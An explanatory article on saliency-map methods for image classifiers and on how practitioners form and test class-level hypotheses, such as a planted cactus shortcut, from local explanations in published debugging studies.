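# From One Explained Image to a Hypothesis About a Class: Local and Global Explanations of Image Classifiers

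## Image classifiers, saliency maps and the two kinds of explanation

An image classifier is a model that takes an image and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as species of bird or kinds of tumour. Most image classifiers are neural networks with millions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell from reading those parameters why the model classified a particular photograph as a woodpecker. Research on explainable AI tries to explain such results. Its most familiar tool for images is the saliency map, which scores each pixel or region of one image by its importance to the model's output. Saliency maps are also called attribution maps, heatmaps or sensitivity maps.

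A saliency map explains a single image, but people who check a classifier usually want to know which features it uses for a whole class. Many of them guess a feature from one map, then look at more images to see whether the guess holds.

### What a classifier computes

For an image $x$ and a class $c$, write $S_c(x)$ for the score that the model gives the class. The model's answer is the class with the highest score, which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, write as

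$$\mathrm{class}(x) = \arg\max_{c} S_c(x).$$

These raw scores can be positive or negative. A last step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to one: $P_c = \exp S_c / \sum_k \exp S_k$. A class's probability can therefore rise just because the scores of other classes fall. For that reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the raw score to generate a typical image for each class.

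Developers train a model by gathering a set of training images, labelling each with its true class, and adjusting the model's settings in small steps so that its probabilities agree better with the labels. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a network this way on 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The training took around 12 days on one graphics card. Developers keep other images back as test images, and the share of these that the finished model classifies correctly is its test accuracy. The test images usually come from the same source as the training images.

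### Four routes to a saliency map

The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* divides saliency methods into those that compute derivatives inside the network and those that alter parts of the image and record how the output changes.

Simonyan and colleagues motivate the simplest derivative method, the input gradient, with an easy case. If the score were a plain weighted sum of the pixel values, $S_c(x) = w^{\top}x + b$, the size of each weight in $w$ would give the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is nothing like a weighted sum. Close to one given image $x_0$, however, a weighted sum approximates it, much as a tangent approximates a curve, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score:

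$$M_c(x_0) = \left.\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}\right|_{x=x_0}.$$

The map shows how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score of class $c$. A colour image has three values per pixel, so Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value of the three derivatives. A single backward pass through the network produces the whole map.

Raw gradient maps tend to look like static on a screen. Smilkov and colleagues suspected the derivative itself. They moved an image in small steps towards a copy that no person could tell from it, and the derivative for a single pixel swung widely on the way, although the model classified every step correctly. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, is to average:

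$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x+\varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

SmoothGrad adds different random noise to each of several copies of the image and averages their gradient maps. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values generally gave the best maps, and using more than about 50 copies changed the maps little. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye because they had no correct map to compare them with.

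Grad-CAM, the method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, stops the gradient before it reaches the pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, whose layers slide small learned filters over their input and produce feature maps, coarse grids that record where each filter responded. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map of the last such layer, $Z$ the number of cells in it, and $S_c$ the class score before the softmax. Then

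$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

Grad-CAM weights each feature map by how strongly an increase in it would raise the score of the class, then adds the weighted maps together. The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, leaving only evidence in favour of the class. For VGG, a widely used network, the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which the software stretches over the photograph. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a block 16 pixels wide, so the map can single out a bird's head in a close photograph but not the ring around its eye.

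Occlusion needs no derivatives at all. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. With $x^{(u)}$ for the image that has the square at position $u$, one can write the drop as

$$O_c(u) = P_c(x) - P_c(x^{(u)}).$$

An occlusion map shows how far the probability of the class falls when a grey square covers each part of the image. In Zeiler and Fergus's photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian" and changed the model's prediction to "tennis ball". The method requires one run of the model for every position of the square. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues got very similar maps from Grad-CAM and from occlusion, and Grad-CAM took orders of magnitude less computation.

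Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, hide several regions at once. Their method is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It cuts the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, makes many copies with a random choice of patches greyed out, runs the classifier on every copy, and fits a weighted sum to the results. Each copy $z$ has a list $z'$ of ones and zeros that records which patches are still visible. LIME looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

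$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w\cdot z'\big)^2,$$

where $f(z)$ is the classifier's probability for the class and $\pi_x(z)$ makes copies close to the original count for more. The weight of a patch estimates how much its presence adds to the probability of the class in images close to this one. To keep the result readable, Ribeiro and colleagues allow only a few weights other than zero, ten in their image example. Some behaviour escapes the method altogether. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of patches can explain it, because the tone lies over the whole picture.

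Gradient methods measure how the score responds to changes too small to see. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a feature can matter a great deal while its derivative is close to zero, because the score has levelled off. Methods that hide a region measure the effect of a large change, but they leave a grey patch in the image. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for microscope slides, warns that such patches do not look like real tissue and distort the map.

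### The woodpecker and the cactus

A bird classifier illustrates the step from image to class. For *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, a 2022 study of how practitioners find faults in vision models, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues trained a model to distinguish ten bird species, including the gila woodpecker. They chose the images so that every training photograph of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus and no other training photograph did. Within the training images, a cactus therefore identifies the gila woodpecker perfectly, even though it is not part of the bird.

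Suppose the model correctly classifies a photograph of a gila woodpecker perched on a cactus. A SmoothGrad map, the type Balayn and colleagues used, might show a dense cluster of bright pixels along the cactus and a few scattered ones on the bird. An occlusion map could show the same pattern in numbers. With invented figures, the model might give "gila woodpecker" a probability of 0.95 for the intact photograph, 0.93 with the grey square over the bird's head and 0.20 with it over the cactus. The map would then have a value of 0.02 at the head and 0.75 at the cactus.

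Neither map labels its bright pixels, so the reader has to interpret them as a concept, meaning a feature that a person can name. The practitioners whom Balayn and colleagues interviewed reasoned with several kinds of concepts: things ("cactus"), attributes ("green"), combinations of the two ("green cactus") and absences ("no cactus"). Choosing a concept is not trivial, since one patch of bright pixels may fit "cactus", "green" and "tall vertical shape" equally well.

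The map directly supports a statement about this photograph, for example that the cactus pixels affected the score for "gila woodpecker" more than the bird's pixels did. The matching hypothesis about the class is that the model predicts "gila woodpecker" when the image contains a cactus. This hypothesis also covers photographs that nobody has looked at yet, and it can be tested. If it is right, the model should give a low "gila woodpecker" score to a gila woodpecker at a garden feeder, and it should classify a goldfinch on a cactus as a gila woodpecker.

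### Local and global explanations

The statement about the one photograph is a local explanation, an account of why the model gave its output for one image. An image together with its local explanation is an explained image. A global explanation describes which features the model generally uses, for one class or for all of them. The hypothesis about the cactus, if true, is part of a global explanation.

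Much of practitioners' work falls between local and global explanations. Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, name one level in between, the cohort, meaning a subgroup of the data or a part of the model's decision space. The subgroup may be a set of errors. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) mentions the false positives of a class, which are the examples a model wrongly assigned to it. The subgroup may also be a pair of classes that the model confuses, such as the downy and the hairy woodpecker, when practitioners want to know which features the model uses to tell them apart.

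Explaining a single class lies further along the scale from local to global. *MELODY* (Chan, Nonato and colleagues, 2020) treats it as a separate task between the two, whereas Balayn and colleagues count it as global explanation. The label matters less than how a user moves along the scale, and Chan and colleagues give a small example of this. A user finds a cat that the model took for a dog, sees from the local explanation that its white skin led to the error, and then wants to inspect every image with that feature.

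Moving from local to global explanations is necessary because neither kind determines the other. Ribeiro and colleagues note that an explanation can match the model's behaviour around one image and still misdescribe the model as a whole, since features that matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa. For instance, a saliency map of a photograph without a cactus cannot give a cactus a high score, even if the model relies heavily on cacti in other images. Yet most available methods are local. Innani and colleagues, who add a regional level between local and global for parts of a slide or whole slides, find this to be true in their field.

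### Overfitting, shortcuts and test accuracy

The cactus is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the available data but has no meaningful connection to the class. Some researchers call this a spurious feature. The cactus is also a planted shortcut. Balayn and colleagues put it into the training data on purpose, so they could compare people's conclusions with a known fault.

Strictly, a model overfits when it does better on its training images than on new images from the same source, though practitioners often use the word for reliance on a shortcut. In the extreme case, memorisation, the model gets training images right by storing their labels, without learning a rule that carries over to new images. For example, it might tie the label "gila woodpecker" to the exact arrangement of clouds in one photograph. New photographs have other clouds, so the fault shows up as lower accuracy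 on test images than on training images.

A shortcut need not open any gap. For $N$ test images $x_i$ with true classes $y_i$,

$$\text{test accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of images with } \mathrm{class}(x_i) = y_i}{N}.$$

This fraction depends only on the model's answers and the labels, not on the features behind the answers. Balayn and colleagues planted a second shortcut, water in the photographs of hooded mergansers, in both the training and the test images. A model that answers "hooded merganser" whenever there is water gets those test images right, so its accuracy on them is as high as that of a model that recognises the bird by its crest.

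Ribeiro and colleagues describe the same problem in a text classifier. Their classifier separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity and got 94% of the held-out posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The held-out posts came from the same collection, so relying on these words helped there too.

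The test accuracy partly reveals the model's reliance on the cactus, because not all the test images contain one. Suppose that the test set holds 100 photographs of each species, that 60 of the gila woodpeckers sit on a cactus, and that the model misclassifies only the other 40. It scores 96% overall and 60% on gila woodpeckers. Someone who reads only the overall score will be satisfied with the model. Even the 60% is not a sign of overfitting in the strict sense, because the test images differ from the training images in how often a cactus appears. Such a difference between a model's training images and the images it later has to classify is called a distribution shift.

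Shifts tend to be larger when a classifier is used outside the laboratory. In the scenario Balayn and colleagues gave their participants, the training images came from a web search, but the system was for bird lovers who want to identify the birds they see in daily life. Some of those birds will be mergansers on dry land, and the water shortcut, which did not lower accuracy on the test images, will produce errors.

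## How practitioners get from one image to a hypothesis about a class

The evidence on how people move from one saliency map to a hypothesis about a class comes from interviews and from sessions where practitioners thought aloud while debugging a model. Balayn and colleagues began their 2022 work with 18 interviews. They described a hypothetical scene classifier to each practitioner, showed sample images with the true labels and the model's predictions, and asked how the practitioner would decide whether the model was ready for use.

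The interviewees built up their view of the whole model by forming a hypothesis from a single image, checking it against more images, and revising it. When whole objects revealed no pattern, some moved to finer concepts, for example from a wing to the differently coloured parts of a wing. They also compared images, asking why the model got one photograph right and another wrong. To shorten the work, some wanted statistics, such as the share of images classified as gila woodpecker in which the model relied on a cactus. A few wanted to remove the cactus from an image and see what the model would predict.

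That is the most careful version of the procedure. Later in the same study, Balayn and colleagues mention that most of these interviewees never validated their hypotheses.

### Where the hypotheses come from

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, describe the start of the procedure in more detail. They interviewed 18 practitioners, each with at least three years in industry or public organisations, about a model that recognises rooms for blind people. The 2022 interviews used the same kind of task with the same number of people, so the two sets should not count as independent evidence.

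Many participants started from the confusion matrix, a table of the model's right and wrong answers. For two classes $A$ and $B$, its cell is

$$C_{AB} = \text{number of test images } x_i \text{ with } y_i = A \text{ and } \mathrm{class}(x_i) = B.$$

The cells on the diagonal, where $A = B$, count correct predictions, and each of the others counts one kind of error. Participants picked a cell with many errors, looked through its images for something that could have misled the model, and then compared them with correctly classified images. Among the sample kitchens, for instance, only the photograph that the model classified as a dining room contained stools, so a participant might guess that the model gives stools more weight than the oven. One participant instead compared the misclassified images with a random sample of the class, drawn to see how varied its images were.

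Participants formed five kinds of hypotheses. The model may use an irrelevant feature, such as treating a sink as a sign of a living room. It may have learned too few features, or it may give the wrong weight to those it has, for example by using tables to identify kitchens and ignoring the stove. The image may lack something the model relies on, such as the bed in a bedroom. Three participants also connected faulty features with "unknown unknowns", images that the model gets wrong with high confidence.

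Participants with little computer-vision experience never suggested that a model relied on an irrelevant feature. Either it did not occur to them that a model could use the wrong features, or they did not know how to find out which features it used. A beginner may therefore not consider that a model recognises the gila woodpecker by a cactus, even with the right image on the screen.

The most experienced participants looked at what the images contained only after trying other network designs, checking the balance of the classes and varying the training settings. One of them explained that he could guess, without opening a picture, that kitchens and dining rooms share furniture. This order makes practical sense, since a poorly trained network may have no stable features worth explaining, but it delays the use of saliency maps.

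Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues, in *What Did My AI Learn?*, treat this kind of work as sensemaking, the gradual fitting of observations into an account that explains them. They derived a framework of how data scientists form ideas about a model's behaviour and used it to design AIFinnity, a tool for analysing models that handle both images and text. Ten data scientists then thought aloud while using the tool to choose an image captioning model. The tool's workflow matched how they reasoned, and they used it to discover and validate a range of model behaviours. Because they were working with captioning models, the study shows that people form and revise hypotheses about more than classifiers. It is only weak evidence for the framework, because it had ten participants and the tool guided them through the framework's steps.

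### What practitioners look for in a saliency map

In the 2022 interviews, participants used saliency maps, or wished they had them, to detect overfitting and to judge whether the model's features made sense. The 2023 interviews show that these two tasks involve reading a map differently. Judging features means asking what the bright pixels depict. To detect overfitting, some experienced participants looked at the overall shape of the bright areas across many images. One said, "Saliency maps are really tiny: it over-trains." He cared more about the general look of the map than about the object it highlighted. He and others had formed their idea of a healthy map over years of practice. The interviews involved no running model, so they cannot establish whether tiny bright areas actually accompany overfitting.

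Some participants used the maps only just before release, as a last check on a few random images. Most also used them to explain a model to clients. The least experienced used maps only to look for problematic features, and some could not think of any use for a map when the interviewers showed them one.

Some participants did not think the features mattered. One said he stopped looking at saliency maps once a model reached 99.9% accuracy. A few argued that an odd feature is not a problem if the predictions are right, and that new images from where the model is used would expose any feature that did cause errors. This is reasonable if such images exist. Photographs of mergansers on dry land, for instance, would expose the water shortcut without a saliency map. Balayn and colleagues reply that contracts or privacy rules can make such images impossible to collect. Another participant objected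 that people often cannot specify what a model ought to look at. For example, a table is a sensible feature for recognizing a dining room, but kitchens also have tables.

### Eighteen practitioners and the bird classifier

For the second part of the 2022 study, Balayn and colleagues built a debugging tool and watched 18 practitioners use it for an hour each. Six had developed a computer-vision model at most once, five had less than four years of experience, and seven had more. In their brief, an intern had trained the bird classifier and left, and the company wanted to know whether it could deploy the model or had to improve it first.

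When participants clicked a cell of the tool's confusion matrix, they saw four columns of images with their SmoothGrad maps. For two species $A$ and $B$, the columns showed correctly classified $A$ images, correctly classified $B$ images, $A$ images misclassified as $B$, and $B$ images misclassified as $A$. A separate page listed global explanations, which were features such as "cactus" with scores for how often each feature occurred and how often it accompanied a correct prediction. The researchers had derived this list from crowd workers' descriptions of saliency maps. Participants could also search for images with a given feature, or consult a page on how an expert would recognise each species.

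Balayn and colleagues planted two kinds of faulty feature: irrelevant ones, and ones that belong to the bird but are not enough to identify it. Some caused errors on the test images, while others left the predictions correct. The researchers call these explicit and implicit failures, respectively.

| Feature the model learned | What is wrong with it | Result on the test images |
|---|---|---|
| Cactus, for the gila woodpecker | Not part of the bird | Errors when the cactus is missing |
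| Water, for the hooded merganser | Not part of the bird | Correct predictions |
| Red, for the pine grosbeak | Fits the males; the females are yellow | Errors on females |
| Green, for the monk parakeet | Too little to identify the species | Correct predictions |

Balayn and colleagues also list the distribution shift between web photographs and everyday sightings among the planted faults.

Participants earned one point for characterising a fault well and proposing a suitable correction, and half a point for characterising it well without a suitable correction. They lost no points for a wrong diagnosis. The average score was 3.5, and the highest was 7, reached by experienced participants. Balayn and colleagues count two-thirds of the practitioners as successful, but they state no maximum score, so the average can't be converted into a share of the faults found.

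The score also reflects some help, because after participants had explored freely, the researchers discussed four specific failures with each of them for consistency. Without prompting, participants generally did not consider that a correct prediction might rely on the wrong features, although some came across such cases by chance. Scores varied widely, partly because people worked at different speeds. Inexperienced participants who found one fault or none did not know where to begin. They also tended to dismiss rare errors as not worth fixing, whereas experienced participants pointed out that an error may be rare in the test set and still do harm.

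Three of the seven most experienced participants found fewer than two faults, and Balayn and colleagues left them out of the plots. These three did not want to debug a model through its features, and one cared only about unknown unknowns. Balayn and colleagues do not state whether the average of 3.5 includes them. If it covers only the other 15 people, adding the three would lower it to about 3. The omission matters more for the comparison by experience. Participants with more experience generally did better, but the plotted results for the top group include only four people, because the three low scorers were left out.

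No group debugged the classifier without explanations, so the study cannot show how much the maps or the list helped. Balayn and colleagues note that the corrections people proposed were more precise than those in the earlier interviews. But the earlier interviewees discussed only a hypothetical model of rooms, with no tool and no images to search.

With 18 participants, the percentages are also very uncertain. Even if the 18 had been a random sample of all practitioners, 12 successes would fit a true success rate between about 44% and 84%, and an error that one person made would fit a rate between about 1% and 26% (95% intervals by Wilson's method). The sample was not random, because Balayn and colleagues recruited through their own networks, professional social networks and participants' contacts. Thinking aloud may also change behaviour, since someone who has to justify each step to a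 researcher will probably take more care than someone working alone before a deadline. A study like this is much better at showing that a way of working or a mistake exists than at showing how common it is.

### From an image to more images, or to the list

Participants mostly began with visible errors, which they usually investigated by starting from local explanations. For example, the model confused some female pine grosbeaks with American goldfinches. A participant clicks on that cell of the confusion matrix and sees the misclassified females next to correctly classified birds of both species. The correctly classified grosbeaks are red, and their maps highlight the red plumage. The females are yellow, like the goldfinches. The participant hypothesises that the model recognises pine grosbeaks by the colour red.

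Participants checked such a hypothesis either by opening the maps of more images or by looking for the feature in the global list. More maps show whether red plumage is highlighted in other grosbeaks too. Finding "red" in the list shows that the feature appears across the data, not only in the few photographs on the screen. Five participants suggested adding classes to the task as a correction, such as separate ones for male and female grosbeaks.

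Practitioners need several examples of the same failure to form a hypothesis this way. When the model mistook a single lesser goldfinch for a hairy woodpecker, only two participants, both very experienced, could suggest a plausible cause. The others said they had no other example to compare it with.

Participants also struggled when they did not know the birds. None had expertise in ornithology, and a bright patch on a wing means little to someone who cannot tell which part of the wing distinguishes the species. They used the written descriptions that accompanied each map to name the patch, or turned to the page of expert features, but they did not consult that page consistently. Two participants correctly worked out that the model had missed the difference in body colour between gila and hairy woodpeckers, which are brown and white respectively. They did not look up the pine grosbeak, so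 they missed the hint that its males and females differ in colour.

### From the list back to single images

Other participants started from the global list. They read down the features for a species and stopped at any that did not belong there, such as water or a branch, or that looked insufficient. For example, the list gave purple alone for the mandarin duck, but a photograph of another bird might have purple in the background. The participants then opened a few images of the species, some classified correctly and some not, to see whether the feature also appeared in the maps.

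Five participants made a quick diagnosis by comparing the list with what they already knew about birds. They spotted the cactus and the water, and noticed that many of the model's features were colours, although it should also have learned shapes.

The two starting points led to overlapping but different findings. Participants could see frequent faults more easily in the list, which ranks features and saves opening every image, but could understand rare failures more easily from the images. Many therefore combined the two. For instance, they saw from the list that the model generally used red to recognise pine grosbeaks. They then opened the only American goldfinch that the model had misclassified as a pine grosbeak and found that the bird looked red because of the photograph's brightness. They could not have found this from the list alone, because it had no entry for brightness.

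Most of the very experienced participants stayed with saliency maps, which they already knew, and were wary of the rest. Less experienced participants moved more easily between the maps and the list, but everyone had to get used to the scores first.

Most participants also preferred to think about two species at a time, since that fits a cell of the confusion matrix. But a feature can separate two species and still matter little among ten. Only one participant raised this problem. That participant kept worrying that a correction for one pair of species would create new errors for another, and got few insights from the tool as a result.

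### Noticing a wrong feature behind correct predictions

When a model uses a wrong feature but still predicts correctly, there is no error to click on, and participants often forgot that a class with high accuracy could have such a feature. Those who noticed these features found them in three ways.

Some practitioners arrived at a hypothesis by accident while investigating an error. The columns next to the misclassified images showed correctly classified ones, whose maps sometimes highlighted something irrelevant. Others opened the global list with no particular failure in mind, and an entry surprised them. The rest went through the diagonal of the confusion matrix, usually from the least accurate class upwards, and checked whether each feature in the maps and descriptions was irrelevant or incomplete.

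Two of these approaches depend on the model's accuracy. A person who follows up errors sees the hooded mergansers only if the model has confused them with another species. A person who starts with the least accurate class reaches a highly accurate one last. The list shows water for the merganser however accurate the model is on that class.

### How the hypotheses went wrong

Some participants formed a hypothesis from very few images, never verified it, and then proposed a correction for a fault the model did not have. They said the global list could have prevented this.

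A subtler mistake was to assume that the features in correctly classified images must be relevant. Participants who assumed this automatically dismissed the features in misclassified images as irrelevant. In an example from Balayn and colleagues, the model classifies one gila woodpecker correctly from the cactus and another incorrectly from the wings. The participants' reasoning would treat the cactus as the feature the model should use instead of the wings. A developer who believed this might collect more photographs with cacti and strengthen the shortcut. Participants reconsidered when the researchers warned them.

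The global list also misled people when they focused on an interesting feature with very low support, meaning one that occurs in very few images. In a made-up example, a feature might occur in 3 out of 500 images, and the model might classify all 3 correctly. The feature would rank at the top by share of correct predictions, with 100%, but would account for almost none of the model's behaviour.

One participant looked at a few images and concluded that the model was biased towards colour for most species. The participant then took images of several other species as confirmation, without asking which colours caused trouble for which birds or looking for other faults. Balayn and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. The hypothesis was partly right, since the researchers had planted faults with red and green. But it was so general that hardly any photograph of a colourful bird could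 count against it, so looking at more of them did little to test it. "The model predicts pine grosbeak when it sees red" is a better hypothesis because one correctly classified yellow grosbeak would cast doubt on it.

Participants made several of these errors because they placed a good deal of trust in the explanations. Only two asked how the tool computed the saliency maps, and none considered that some bright pixels might be noise. Four questioned the global list, pointing out that a crowd worker's label of "cactus" for a bright patch doesn't show whether the model responds to the object, its colour or its texture. However, participants who were stuck went on to find faults with little help, after the researchers told them how others had used the explanations.

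### Why so many hypotheses go unchecked

Practitioners say that checking takes time. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023) interviewed five engineers who use saliency maps in their work and had about five years of experience on average for *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*. The engineers went through several rounds of choosing images, generating maps and revising their assumptions, and found it exhausting. One said he would like to see the map of every image, but writing the code to lay them out took effort and became impractical as the dataset grew. He usually settled for the images of one category with many errors, or only some of them. Another had a classifier with more than 4,000 classes and could look into only a few major ones.

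People who don't have time to inspect every image look at the errors, so they miss shortcuts that cause no errors. One of the five engineers found it very difficult to check the maps of correctly classified images, but he was uneasy about judging a model without checking them.

The engineers doubted their own conclusions as well. They often relied on "gut feeling" to decide whether a few strange maps showed a pattern or noise, and they could not be sure they had covered every important weakness. One compared using saliency maps to cherry-picking, since a person can show a few maps to argue that a model looks at the right things, or a few others to argue the opposite. Another wanted a measure of how much the cases he had found mattered for the whole dataset. The five engineers were recruited through a company bulletin and the researchers' acquaintances, so they cannot represent the profession.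 Their complaint about selection is still sound, because images picked out for looking suspicious cannot be used to estimate how often the model behaves that way.

The practitioners in the 2023 interviews by Balayn and colleagues often went straight to a correction and used the result to test their hypothesis. They changed the data or the training, retrained the model and looked for an improvement. This is slow, and an improvement can have causes other than the hypothesized one. If a developer adds photographs of gila woodpeckers without cacti and accuracy rises, the model may have stopped relying on the cactus, or it may have improved because the new photographs also add new poses, distances and light.

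Only three of the 18 participants tested a hypothesis by other means. They searched for images, or altered existing ones, to get some with only the suspected feature or everything except it, and checked whether the model responded as expected. To test whether a model recognised kitchens by the colour white, one participant said he would cover everything that was not white and see whether the probability of "kitchen" went up. If it did, he would look for more kitchens in other colours to train on. Participants called this kind of test difficult and wanted better support for it.

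The search page in the bird study offered an easier substitute. Participants could check whether a feature occurred only in images where the model made a particular confusion, and some ran two searches that differed by a single feature to see how much that feature affected the predictions. Half of the 18 participants used the page. Three said that searching works best for someone who already knows which features to suspect. One expert, who works with X-ray images, wanted to search directly for things in the background that a model might wrongly learn, such as part of a pacemaker.

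## What a single saliency map can and cannot establish

A single saliency map can establish only narrow claims, yet practitioners who stop after one map use it to support a claim about every image of a class. If covering the cactus with a grey square sharply lowers the probability of "gila woodpecker", the model responds to something in that part of that photograph, or to the grey square itself. This is good evidence against the model using only the bird. It does not show what the model responded to, whether the bird alone would have been enough, or what the model will do with the next photograph.

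### A bright region does not name a property

If a saliency map for "gila woodpecker" highlights a cactus, the classifier may be responding to the cactus as a whole, its green color, its spines, its ribbed texture or the desert scenery. The map alone can't distinguish these hypotheses, but testing other images can. If the feature is green, a parakeet among leaves should get a high "gila woodpecker" score. If it is desert scenery, a goldfinch on bare sand should get a high score.

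Doctors face the same ambiguity in saliency maps of electrocardiograms. *Signal or noise?*, a 2026 evaluation of saliency methods for these recordings, gives the example of a highlighted T-wave, one of the bumps in the trace of a heartbeat. The map looks the same whether the model is using the wave's height, its shape, or the length of the QT interval, which ends with the T-wave.

A region can also matter to the model without being evidence for the class. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the label but help the model use another variable. Suppose the brownness of a bird's plumage is $a$ and the tint of the daylight is $d$, and the two are independent. A pixel on the bird has the value $x_1 = a + d$, and a pixel of sky has the value $x_2 = d$. The sky pixel carries no information about the species, yet the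 best score for brown plumage is $x_1 - x_2 = a$, which gives the sky a weight of $-1$. Gradient maps, LIME and several other popular methods therefore assign importance to the sky. They describe the model correctly, but it would be wrong to conclude that this kind of sky makes the model predict "gila woodpecker".

### Two models with the same map

Even when a reader names the right features, one map can fit models that behave differently. Let $c$ be 1 when a cactus is visible and 0 when it is not, and let $w$ do the same for the woodpecker's wing. Model A needs only one of the two features, while model B gives half a point for each:

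$$S_A(c,w) = \max(c,w), \qquad S_B(c,w) = \frac{c+w}{2}.$$

Both models give a score of 1 to a photograph with a cactus and a wing, and 0 to a photograph with neither.

One way to divide the score between the features is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among its members. For an image, one starts with every feature hidden, reveals them one at a time, and notes how much each raises the score. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. SHAP, a widely used explanation method, estimates these values. With two features there are only two orders, so the value of the cactus is

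$$\phi_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[S(1,0)-S(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[S(1,1)-S(0,1)\big].$$

In model A, the cactus adds 1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages to 1/2. In model B, it adds 1/2 either way. The same holds for the wing, so the two models get identical maps.

| For a photograph with a cactus and a wing | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of cactus and wing | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
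| Score after removing the cactus | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score after removing the wing | 1 | 0.5 |
| Occlusion values of cactus and wing | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

A model that requires both features, with the score $c \cdot w$, also gives them Shapley values of 1/2 each, and its score drops to 0 when the cactus is removed. A user therefore cannot tell from equal Shapley values whether the model needs the cactus.

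Occlusion does distinguish the two models, but its map of model A is misleading in another way. Either the cactus or the wing is enough for the full score, so covering only one of them changes nothing. The map is therefore blank, and someone who saw only this map would have no reason to suspect that model A gives the full score to any bird pictured with a cactus.

Real networks behave like model A on some images. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a research group's review of its own work, describes a photograph of a school bus in which a small patch was enough for a confident prediction. The network was still confident when the researchers removed only that patch.

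### How many regions of one image suffice

Members of the same group set out to measure how common this is. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each image into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and looked for what they call minimal sufficient explanations. A set of patches $N$ qualifies if the network, seeing only those patches, keeps at least 90% of its confidence in the class,

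$$f_c(N) \ge 0.9\, f_c(x),$$

and if no smaller set inside $N$ does. Nobody can try every combination of 49 patches. The researchers used a beam search, which starts from the patches that a saliency map rates highest, adds one patch at a time and keeps only the most promising combinations.

For a VGG network on ImageNet photographs, the search found that ten or fewer patches (ten cover about 20% of the picture) were enough in 80% of the images. Regions of that size chosen by Grad-CAM were enough in only about half.

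Shitole and colleagues report an average of about two separate regions per image if the regions may not share a patch, and about five if they may share one. These averages do not fit their own breakdown by image. In the widest search, 79% of images have only one region under the stricter rule and 59% under the looser one, while 18% and 31% have two to five. The group's later review gives about 30% for the looser rule, so that figure seems the safer one. It may be an undercount, since the search starts from patches that one saliency map already highlights. The result also depends on how the software hides the rest of the image, because smaller regions were enough when it blurred the rest than when it blacked it out.

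Shitole and colleagues devised the structured attention graph to display several regions at once. It shows up to three sufficient regions at the top. Below each region, it shows versions with one more patch missing, each labelled with the network's confidence. For the woodpecker photograph, one top region might contain only cactus and another only wing, which would reveal the behaviour of model A.

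The researchers tested the graphs on 60 students. Each student saw ten photographs, each with two versions that had different parts covered, and predicted which version the network would score higher for the original class. Students with the graphs averaged 8.6 correct answers out of 10, compared with 5.3 for those with Grad-CAM and 5.4 for those with I-GOS, the group's own earlier saliency method. Guessing would average 5. Students with the graphs were more confident when they were right, whereas students with ordinary maps were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

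*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that the graphs took 70% more time on average than ordinary heatmaps. Accuracy with the graphs was only 66% before the group added a function that highlights the parts of the graph relevant to a question. The test also suited the graphs, because the photographs had several sufficient regions and the questions asked about covered patches, which is what the graphs show. The low scores for ordinary heatmaps matter more here, because these students had a map of the same image they were asked about, and it barely helped them predict what would happen when part of that image was covered.

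### Sufficient pixels that nobody can name

A patch in a 7 by 7 grid is large enough to show a wing, but networks can classify images from far less. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They masked pixels one at a time, always choosing the pixel whose loss reduced the network's confidence least, until only 5% were left, or about 50 of the 1,024 pixels in each image. One network classified 94.8% of these remnants correctly, compared with about 95% of the full images. On average, the networks in the study were slightly more confident about the remnants than about the full images. Four people who tried to classify remnants of 100 images got 19.2% right.

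Larger photographs gave similar results. A network trained on ImageNet needed, on average, only 9% of an image to reach 90% confidence. The sufficient pixels were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table in a photograph of a pizza, and in the sky in a photograph of a traffic light.

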